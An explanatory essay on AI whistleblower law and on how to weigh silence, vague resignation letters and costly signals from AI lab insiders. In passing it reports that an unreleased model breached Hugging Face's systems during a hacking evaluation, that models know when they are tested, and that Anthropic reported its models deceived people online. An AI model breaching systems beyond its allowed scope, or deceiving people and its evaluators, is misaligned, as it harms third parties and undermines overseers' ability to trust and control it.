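In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter made no allegation about a particular model. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks the signatories feared were not illegal.

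They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. To stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop using vested equity as punishment for such criticism.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
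4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Only the last would have let an insider publish the score of an unreleased model. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that people should first use an adequate internal process, once one existed.

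Meanwhile, in June, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people, by contract or otherwise, from reporting possible securities violations to it. The whistleblowers could therefore challenge OpenAI's agreements without proving anything about its models. Their lawyers followed the complaint with a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July, which became public on 13 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) set out the accusation that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from raising concerns with federal regulators.

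The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican whose staff had asked for records twice in July, asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new ones by 15 August (Grassley, 2024). The lawyers alleged that the contracts were illegal. Altman had admitted in May that the exit terms had threatened people's equity, so that was no longer in dispute.

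### What the law protects in December 2026

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most compute-intensive models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers or using contracts to stop them. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with power to investigate. They may report a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. That risk can come from developing a model or using it internally, so the law covers unreleased models.

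The threshold is high, though, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Act also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator qualifies, but a pretraining researcher probably doesn't, and an outside contractor certainly doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

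Other employees can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the section applies to every industry but protects only reports of suspected violations of law made to a government agency or to someone with authority over the employee. A pretraining researcher could use it to report that a company had broken SB 53, but not to report that a legal model was dangerous.

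SB 53 also requires developers to give staff an annual written notice of their rights and an anonymous internal channel for concerns. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Under these rules, companies may resolve problems that outsiders never hear about.

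The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers, contractors, job applicants and others who report a breach they learned of through work, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. Since August 2026 it has also covered infringements of the AI Act. People may report inside the company or to the authorities. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. In those cases they are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, provided they reasonably thought the disclosure necessary to reveal the breach.

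But the directive covers only reports about breaches of law, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Lawyers dispute how far this exemption covers a model that a company uses only internally. An insider who reports false documentation for a model on sale in Europe has a strong claim to protection, but one who reports a frightening test result from an unreleased prototype may not. An engineer in San Francisco might also struggle to use the directive, because member states apply it through their own national laws.

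The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered whether current law would protect an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. They found the answer unclear, since federal protections for private employees generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. California's SB 53 might not have protected the employee either, unless they had feared catastrophic damage.

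The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let others steal AI technology, or "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security. They could report inside the company, to a regulator, to the attorney general or to Congress, and no contract could waive that right. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analysed the bill's gaps in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for AIWI, which supports the bill. The bill protects reports of danger only if the company "failed to appropriately respond". That phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law, so an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, even though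 states have passed most of the AI rules. On their reading it also leaves out staff of independent organisations that test a company's models, and it does not protect disclosures to the public.

None of this is law yet. Grassley introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version had been in committee since May 2025, and as of 26 November the committee had not met to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House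 Democratic Leadership* (2026). If the protections don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Companies have also made their own promises. In October 2024, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy, which offers an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised that any non-disparagement clause it did use would allow the person to reveal that the clause existed. Anthropic's policy goes further than the statutes in covering speech to the public. Neither company's promise lets an employee publish confidential test results for an unreleased model, and a company can change its own policy.

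The table applies the laws and the bill to four disclosures about an unreleased model.

| Disclosure | SB 53 | California's general law | EU directive | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety evaluator tells a federal authority that the model could help someone kill thousands, though no law has been broken | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
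| A pretraining researcher tells the state attorney general that the company broke SB 53 | Probably not | Yes | Only if it also broke EU law | Only if it also broke federal law |
| An outside tester tells a regulator that the company unlawfully hid bad results | No | Probably not | Yes, if EU law was broken | Probably not |
| An employee gives a newspaper the test scores | No | No | Only in limited cases | No |

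An insider with complete legal protection may still be unable to tell the public anything. Outsiders then can't distinguish an engineer who has sent evidence to the attorney general from one who noticed nothing.

### What silence is worth

People often argue that if something were badly wrong at an AI company, a former employee would have said so. The strength of that argument depends on whether former employees were free to speak.

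Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company overrode a failed safety test of an unreleased model. A former evaluator who is free to speak would report the override with 60% probability if it happened, and with 5% probability, by mistake or from malice, if it didn't. If the evaluator says nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.95 = 0.42, which lowers the listener's probability from 30% to 15%.

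Suppose the evaluator has signed an agreement that silences 19 out of 20 people who would otherwise have spoken, whether or not their story is true. The chance of speaking falls to 0.03 if the story is true and 0.0025 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for silence therefore rises to 0.97, and a listener who hears nothing ends with a probability of 29%.

| What the listener knows about the evaluator | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the company overrode the test |
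|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 0.42 | 15% |
| 80% likely to be under the agreement | 0.87 | 27% |
| Certainly under the agreement | 0.97 | 29% |

If the evaluator does speak, the ratio is 12 in every row (0.6 ÷ 0.05, or 0.03 ÷ 0.0025), and the probability rises to 84%. An agreement that deters true and false accusations equally makes silence less informative without changing how informative speech is. Real agreements may deter one kind more than the other, which would also change the ratio for speech.

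The middle row roughly describes the position of anyone watching OpenAI before May 2024, when outsiders could not tell who had signed. Former employees who were free of the agreement could help by saying so, as Cullen O'Keefe did when he stated publicly that he was under no non-disparagement obligation to the company. Such statements also give listeners more reason to think that a former employee who makes none is bound. If 80% of former employees are under the agreement and half of the others announce that they are free, then 90 of every 100 make no announcement, and 80 of those 90, or 89%, are under the agreement.

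If the company then releases most of them, so that only 20% remain bound, the same calculation gives 33%. Silence about the test now lowers the listener's estimate from 30% to 21%, whereas before the release the estimate would hardly have changed. A release therefore makes the silence of former employees more informative, including the silence of those who never had anything to say. That silence also counts more in the company's favor, which is one reason an honest company should want to release people in a way that outsiders can verify.

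Silence from ten evaluators may be no stronger evidence against a claim than silence from one, because former colleagues often have the same reasons for keeping quiet. They may own shares in the company, or none of them may have worked on the test in question. If ten evaluators who were free to speak each decided independently to say nothing, the ratio would be 0.42 to the tenth power, and the listener could almost dismiss the claim. Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that some common reason silences all ten, and that otherwise they decide independently. The probability that all ten stay silent is then 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.72 if it is false. That is a ratio of 0.42, the same as for one silent evaluator the listener knew was free to speak.

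Praise is better evidence when the audience knows the speaker was free to criticise. Under a non-disparagement agreement, someone who thinks that a company's researchers are excellent but its testing is reckless can say only the first part, and the audience hears an endorsement. Praise from someone who was free to criticise may still reflect friendship or shares in the company.

Few insiders are free to say everything. The OpenAI employees released from non-disparagement agreements in 2024 could call the company reckless, but they still could not publish confidential test results. If one of them criticises the company without giving a score or a date, the omission is only weak evidence that no such details exist, because the confidentiality agreement would have kept them out even if they did. If the same person is asked directly whether the company's testing is adequate and declines to answer,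 the refusal is still hard to interpret, but a ban on criticism no longer explains it.

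## Resignation statements that give no particulars

Since 2024 several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have announced their departures in public statements that readers took as warnings, even though most of them described no particular event, test or model. Anyone judging such a statement has to separate what the writer asserted from what the wording implied and from what readers added afterwards, which in the best-known case was nearly everything.

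### Five departures in their own words

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. In his post, reproduced in investingLive's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever is leaving the firm* (2024), he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". He said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human can) "that is both safe and beneficial". He said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him and would give details later.

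Sutskever asserted no danger and implied little beyond a wish to do something else. Many readers still asked what he had seen, and *‘What did he see???’* (Ettinger) reported the theory that he had come across something he didn't like. The theory was older than the resignation. In November 2023, after Sutskever had backed the brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive, Elon Musk suggested that "something scared" Sutskever, according to *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023). Others thought he had glimpsed AGI in Q*, a rumoured OpenAI breakthrough, but Altman replied, "Ilya has not seen AGI," as quoted in Analytics India Magazine. A reader who finds a warning in Sutskever's post has to assume that he didn't mean what he wrote about safety. A non-disparagement agreement could have kept him from criticising OpenAI, but it would not have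 required him to express confidence in it, though courtesy might have led him to do so.

Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's team on controlling smarter-than-human AI, resigned within hours of him and at first gave no reason (The Decoder, 2024). Three days later he explained, in posts quoted by Fortune (2024), that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His job had let him observe the conduct he was criticizing. He implied that OpenAI had released products with too little safety work behind them, but he didn't say which ones. Anyone who concluded that a frightening unreleased model had driven him out was guessing. His charge was general, but budgets, staffing and testing schedules could help to test it, and the press later reported that his team had never received the computing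 power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade this sort of criticism, so Leike had presumably either not signed it or decided to ignore it.

Steven Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024, after four years of safety work, and announced it in January 2025. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system working towards human goals (OODA Loop quotes both). Cuthbertson (2025), in *OpenAI employee ‘terrified’ of AI pace quits ChatGPT creator*, reported that he also wondered whether humanity would survive. Adler could speak from experience about alignment work at OpenAI, though not at every other lab. He implied that OpenAI was part of the gamble but accused it of nothing specific. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025) presented his fear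 as his reason for resigning, but he wrote two months after leaving that the pace of development terrified him "these days".

*Why I Left Anthropic* contains the letter in which Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team in February 2026. In it, he is full of praise for his colleagues and warns that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". In the passage that drew most attention, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

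Sharma said there was pressure, and he implied that people at Anthropic sometimes gave in to it. The Decoder took him to be suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles, but Sharma described no change over time. In a footnote he named two internal documents in which he had written about the pressures in more detail, and said that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. One title refers to planning for uncertain and dangerous futures, the other to making the company more open and accountable internally. Both sound more like proposals than reports of an incident, though a title is weak evidence of a document's contents.

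Sharma's last day at Anthropic was Monday 9 February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day, after two years working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarised. She objected to one decision, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. She didn't oppose advertising as such, but users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she thought using this material to sell advertisements could lead to manipulation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she didn't trust OpenAI to keep its promises about this.

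Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* praised Hitzig for warning of something "real and imminent", unlike Sharma's "vague, unnamed crisis". Her essay was more specific, but the advertisements were already public, so she could name the decision without revealing a secret. A researcher alarmed by a test of an unreleased model doesn't have that option. The difference between the two statements may therefore be due as much to their subject matter as to the people who wrote them.

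### Five explanations for vagueness

Someone who resigns may give no particulars because a contract forbids it, or because they want to spare former colleagues, whether over a scandal or an ordinary quarrel. The details may also be dangerous. For example, someone who has found that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen should not publish the questions that produced them. The speaker may have no particulars to give, only a general worry based on public facts. Or the speaker may want publicity, and ominous hints may be used because they attract more attention than dull details would.

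Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a departing safety researcher knows of a serious, undisclosed danger in an unreleased model. The middle columns of the table give invented chances that such a researcher would issue a vague warning mainly for the reason shown. In the remaining cases, the researcher gives details or leaves without a warning.

| Main reason for vagueness | Chance if there is a hidden danger | Chance if there is none | Probability of a hidden danger if the listener learns that this is the reason |
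|---|---|---|---|
| A contract forbids details | 25% | 5% | 36% |
| Courtesy to colleagues | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The details are sensitive | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| General worry | 10% | 25% | 4% |
| Publicity | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Any of these | 65% | 50% | 13% |

As long as all five explanations are possible, the likelihood ratio of the warning is 0.65 ÷ 0.50 = 1.3, and the listener's probability rises from 10% to 13%. Finding out why the speaker was vague could raise it to 36% or lower it to 4%.

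The estimate depends most on whether a contract restricts the speaker. If the listener knows that nothing prevents the speaker from giving details, and people who would have been vague because of a contract now speak plainly, the chance of a vague warning falls to 40% when there is a hidden danger and 45% when there isn't. A vague warning then becomes slight evidence against a hidden danger, lowering its probability to 9%. In practice, former employees almost always still have a duty of confidentiality, so a listener can seldom rule out a contract as the reason for the vagueness.

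Custom can also make these letters weaker evidence. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quoted a commenter who joked that the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre". If people with nothing to hide start writing such letters because their predecessors did, the 50% rises. If it reached 65% and the other column stayed the same, a listener would learn nothing about hidden dangers from a letter.

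### What later facts can show

An interview is the simplest test, because a journalist can ask for particulars directly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, NPR's Scott Detrow asked him what he had seen. According to the transcript in WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon answered that it was mostly that AI systems' abilities were growing rapidly and nobody yet knew how to control them safely. Detrow then asked what was already happening that worried him, and Coxon described the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was already public. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had left OpenAI before the attack and presumably learned of it much as outsiders did. He did tell Axios from experience that models know when people are testing them, which he called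 "just a daily fact" of working with them, but he didn't say which models he meant.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who had left the team shortly before, agreed with Coxon that the companies were on track to impose an unprecedented risk on society. As evidence he pointed to the same attack and to Anthropic's published report that its models had deceived people online.

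General worry explains both men's answers better than knowledge of a secret does. Either man could still be keeping a secret, because a duty of confidentiality covers interviews too. But someone in that position can decline to answer or, as Sharma did in his footnote, say that a contract prevents it. Coxon instead volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which no contract would have required him to say.

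Whether a researcher later signed a public letter is weaker evidence of why their statement was vague. Neither Sutskever nor Leike signed the June 2024 open letter in which insiders complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, as the Star-Advertiser reported in *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*. Suppose a departed researcher would sign with probability 0.4 if a contract had kept their statement vague, and 0.1 otherwise. A signature would then multiply the odds of the contract explanation by four, while a missing signature would cut them by only about a third (0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67). Sutskever had an ordinary reason to stay out of a dispute with OpenAI, since he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, later that month (Fortune, 2024). The company also explains the "personally meaningful" project without a frightening discovery.

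Months of silence after a resignation are evidence against a hidden danger only if the person has had a safe opportunity to give details, for example in testimony to a legislature or after being released from the contract. Sharma announced that he was entering a period of silence, so his failure to elaborate in the following weeks is almost no evidence about a hidden danger. It is evidence that he wasn't seeking publicity, because podcasts and news programmes had just invited him to appear.

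Timing is a poor guide to whether someone wants publicity. BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* describes it as interesting that Adler waited two months and then announced his departure on the day news about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shook the stock market. Someone looking for an audience might choose such a day, but so might someone worried about an AI race who had just watched a new competitor catch up.

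A large audience does not make a resignation statement more credible, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg found that Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views, Leike's 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million. Leike was the most senior of the three and made the most specific charge. Lichtenberg attributed much of Coxon's reach to timing, since the public had turned against data centres during 2026.

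### Why detail cuts both ways

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organisers of the June 2024 letter, also made a detailed claim. He told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

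Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He evidently accepted that the tests had taken place, so much of the dispute was about which model Microsoft had used, and the company's records could settle that. Kokotajlo had also said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. OpenAI answered the group's broader accusations in general terms, saying that it was proud of its safety record, thought debate was crucial and had channels for employees to raise concerns. When a charge is specific, the company can deny it directly and other people can check whether the denial is true.

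A detailed account has more parts that could be false. Kokotajlo's has at least four: the tests, the model, the missing approval and the board's inaction. If each part had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole account would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. The broader claim that Microsoft had at some point bypassed the board must be at least as probable as any detailed version of it, because the detailed version can be true only if the broader claim is. This holds even if the detailed version sounds more convincing.

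Details don't prove that someone had access to the system, either. Kokotajlo was reporting what others had told him, and some of them only believed that the model was GPT-4. A liar can also supply a date, a room and a line of dialogue. If liars and honest witnesses both give such details 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the details don't help to tell them apart. Details that others can check are more useful, because a liar who gives them risks exposure. If honest witnesses give checkable details 80% of the time and liars only 20%, the ratio is 4.

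Detail can therefore make the central claim more believable even though the full story remains doubtful. In the example of the departing researcher, the probability of a hidden danger starts at 10%. A vague warning raises it to 13%. An account with checkable details and a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to 31% before anyone checks them. If the account contains five details, each with a 90% chance of being right when the danger is real, all five are right with probability 0.59. The probability that the danger is real and every detail is right is then only about 18%. A listener who finds one wrong date should correct the date and keep most of the belief in the danger, unless the error suggests that the witness was never there. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the anonymous letter in the Gates case this way after it proved wrong about Sue Gates's flight home.

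### The complaint about withheld facts

Many journalists are impatient with warnings that lack details. On the day of the 2024 letter, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the charges thin and complained that the signatories did not connect their fears to their companies' products and policies. It said readers would see their existing views about AI safety in the letter. Gizmodo was harsher about Sharma in 2026. He had written that he hoped to study poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech", and Gizmodo wished him good luck after asking whether he would tell the public what he had seen at Anthropic.

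This complaint is partly fair. If vague warnings raise a careful listener's estimate from 10% to 13%, people who want to change minds need to be more specific, and confidentiality doesn't excuse all of the vagueness. Sharma could probably have said, without revealing a secret, whether the pressures he meant concerned release dates, research funding or something else.

Still, readers have good reasons not to dismiss a warning because it is vague. Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might explain the missing details, and its author sympathised with people who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, since journalists often do the same. If the public ignored every warning without particulars, a company could neutralise its critics by making the particulars confidential.

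A warning can also be right without relying on inside information. Adler's statement that no lab had solved alignment didn't depend on a secret, and outsiders can assess his argument that racing makes a solution less likely. Asked about people who dismissed him as another source of AI hype, Coxon told them to "just assess the arguments yourself". That is sensible advice, but in giving it he concedes that his position gave him little special authority on the question.

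Whether someone should investigate is a separate question from what a listener should believe. If an inquiry costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if there is a hidden danger, it is worth holding whenever the probability of a danger exceeds 5%. It was therefore already worth holding at 10%, before the researcher wrote anything, and the vague warning, which raised the probability to 13%, did little to strengthen the case. The warning did give investigators the name of someone to question.

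A departing researcher bound by confidentiality can still make a warning easier to judge. They can usually say, without revealing test results, whether it rests on a particular event or a general trend, whether they saw the evidence themselves, and whether they have reported it to anyone with the power to investigate. Sharma helped somewhat by giving the titles of his two documents, so a reporter or regulator at least knows what to ask Anthropic for.

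## Costly signals and cheap talk

Anyone can write an ominous resignation letter, so a careful listener learns little from one. Many people give a warning more weight when its author has given up a fortune. Whether they should depends on both what the author gave up and what the author stood to gain. Michael Spence's model of costly signals explains when a sacrifice makes a speaker more believable, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of cheap talk shows how much a listener can learn from statements that require no sacrifice.

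### When a sacrifice separates the sincere from the insincere

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses hiring as its example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is but can see a degree. The degree signals ability only if able applicants find it worth the effort and less able ones don't. If studying takes less effort for able people, this is true at some wages. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the courses taught nothing useful.

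Suppose an insider has to give up $2 million in shares to issue a public warning. A sincere speaker believes the warning and values getting it heard at $3 million, so speaking leaves that person $1 million better off by their own reckoning. An opportunist doesn't believe the warning and wants only the attention. If the attention is worth $0.5 million to the opportunist, speaking would mean a loss of $1.5 million, so the opportunist keeps quiet. A listener who knows these figures can conclude that anyone who gives up the shares believes the warning.

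| Speaker | Value of speaking | Shares given up | Net result | Speaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | $3 million | $2 million | +$1 million | Yes |
| Opportunist, modest fame | $0.5 million | $2 million | −$1.5 million | No |
| Opportunist, great fame | $2.5 million | $2 million | +$0.5 million | Yes |

In the last row the opportunist gives up the shares too, so the listener sees the same $2 million sacrifice from both kinds of speaker and can't tell them apart. To separate them, the price has to be more than speaking is worth to an opportunist but less than it is worth to a sincere person, and at $4 million neither would speak.

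In practice people vary, so a sacrifice only shifts the odds that a speaker is sincere. If 40% of sincere insiders would give up their shares and 10% of opportunists would, the likelihood ratio is 4. A listener who had thought the speaker equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic should, after the sacrifice, think them 80% likely to be sincere.

This still doesn't settle whether the claim is true. In the earlier example, an employee says that a company cut short its safety tests, which the listener had thought 10% likely. A sincere employee might make this accusation with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.15 if it is false, because honest people misunderstand things. An opportunist might make it with probability 0.3 either way.

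| Probability that the employee is sincere | Likelihood ratio of the accusation | Probability that the accusation is true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 3 | 25% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

The sacrifice moves the listener from the first row to the second. Even a very large sacrifice can't take the listener past 31%, because it doesn't reduce honest mistakes.

### What words alone can convey

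Most of what insiders tell the public is hard to check, and they lose nothing by saying it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel asked whether a listener can learn anything from such talk when the speaker wants the listener to act a little differently than the facts warrant.

Let the danger of an unreleased model be a number *d* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The insider knows *d*, but the public has to choose a level of precaution, *a*, without knowing it. The public's loss is (*a* − *d*)², so it wants precaution to match the danger exactly. The insider's loss is (*a* − *d* − *b*)², so the insider wants precaution to exceed the danger by *b*, the insider's bias. A bias of 0.05 could describe a researcher acting in good faith who is slightly more cautious than the public would be if it knew the same facts.

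Even this small difference makes exact numbers unreliable. If the public took the insider's figures at face value, an insider who knew that the danger was 0.40 would say 0.45. The public would learn to subtract 0.05, the insider would then add 0.10, and the figures would soon mean nothing. A few broad messages, such as "low", "moderate" and "severe", can still be informative, as long as no insider gains by switching from the right one to its neighbour.

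An insider whose knowledge falls exactly on the border between two messages must find them equally attractive. When the public hears a message, it chooses the middle of the range that the message covers. If the border is at *c*, the insider there wants precaution of *c* + *b*, which must lie halfway between the middles of the ranges on either side. If the lower range starts at *p* and the upper one ends at *q*, this means:

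(*p* + 2*c* + *q*) ÷ 4 = *c* + *b*, so (*q* − *c*) − (*c* − *p*) = 4*b*

Each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 when the bias is 0.05. With three messages, the lengths are *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. They add up to 1, so *x* is about 0.13. A fourth message is impossible because the extra lengths alone (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) would exceed 1.

| Message | Danger it covers | Precaution the public chooses | How often the insider sends it |
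|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 13% |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 53% |

The most alarming message covers more than half the scale, so a listener knows that the danger is at least moderate but can't tell whether it is moderate or catastrophic. The reassuring message is much more precise, because an insider who wants extra caution has no reason to play the danger down. A speaker who wants too little caution, as a company with a product to launch might, gives vague reassurances and precise alarms.

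A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven distinct messages are possible. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two are impossible, and the public learns nothing from what the insider says. These are upper limits. If the public has decided to ignore insiders, insiders have no reason to choose their words carefully, and their statements convey nothing, whatever their bias.

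The model assumes that the listener knows the speaker's bias, which outsiders rarely do. It also assumes that the speaker can't prove anything and faces no penalty for lying. But an insider could offer proof by publishing a document, and one who testifies under oath, as Coxon later did, can be punished for lying.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign an exit agreement, although departing employees who refused could lose their vested shares. He said he was risking about 85% of his family's net worth. That May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's shares, and he kept his.

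A signal depends on what the person expected to lose when making the choice, so Kokotajlo's decision could be a signal even though he lost nothing in the end. If he thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would cancel his shares, his expected loss was about 42% of his family's wealth, and at 10% it was about 8.5%. OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity suggests that the risk was at the lower end, but Kokotajlo could hardly have known that, because the agreement was secret.

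The secrecy also makes opportunism an unlikely explanation. He refused before the press had reported the terms, so he had no particular reason to expect headlines. In Spence's framework, the cost was high and the likely gain from fame was low.

The refusal also preserved his right to criticise OpenAI. Someone with no criticisms would have had little reason to risk so much for that right, except perhaps out of a principled objection to gagging clauses. So the refusal is good evidence that Kokotajlo either had serious criticisms or cared a great deal about being free to make them. It is almost no evidence for his later account of Microsoft's tests in India, because he had heard about them from others, who could have told him the wrong model name.

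### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Coxon's case is harder, because the possible gains were larger. On 8 September 2026 the researcher announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, most of them at OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) correctly reported that the three years covered both companies, but its headline wrongly placed all of them at Anthropic.

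He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and builds its own successors. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful.

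In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". He added that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed their fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the resignation, also quotes his proposed remedy, which might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". However, he said in the thread that he was optimistic about coordination, because the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more achievable. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed the thread in Turkish.

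Coxon gave no test results and described no incident that outsiders did not already know about. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His fear was about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." In the cheap-talk model, this admission is more informative than his warning because it is reassuring and comes from someone who wants more caution. But he had little time to watch Anthropic's safety work from the inside, because he moved to safety research just a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

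### What Coxon gave up, and what he kept

Anthropic's staff had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, and Coxon told Mills that he had left after four. He therefore gave up the prospect of shares, although *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he gave up his shares. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked shares he had already earned. Coxon's prospective shares looked valuable, since Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June and reportedly hoped to list by mid-October at a value near $2 trillion. It listed in November at $1.5 trillion, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises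 hopes for a charitable windfall*).

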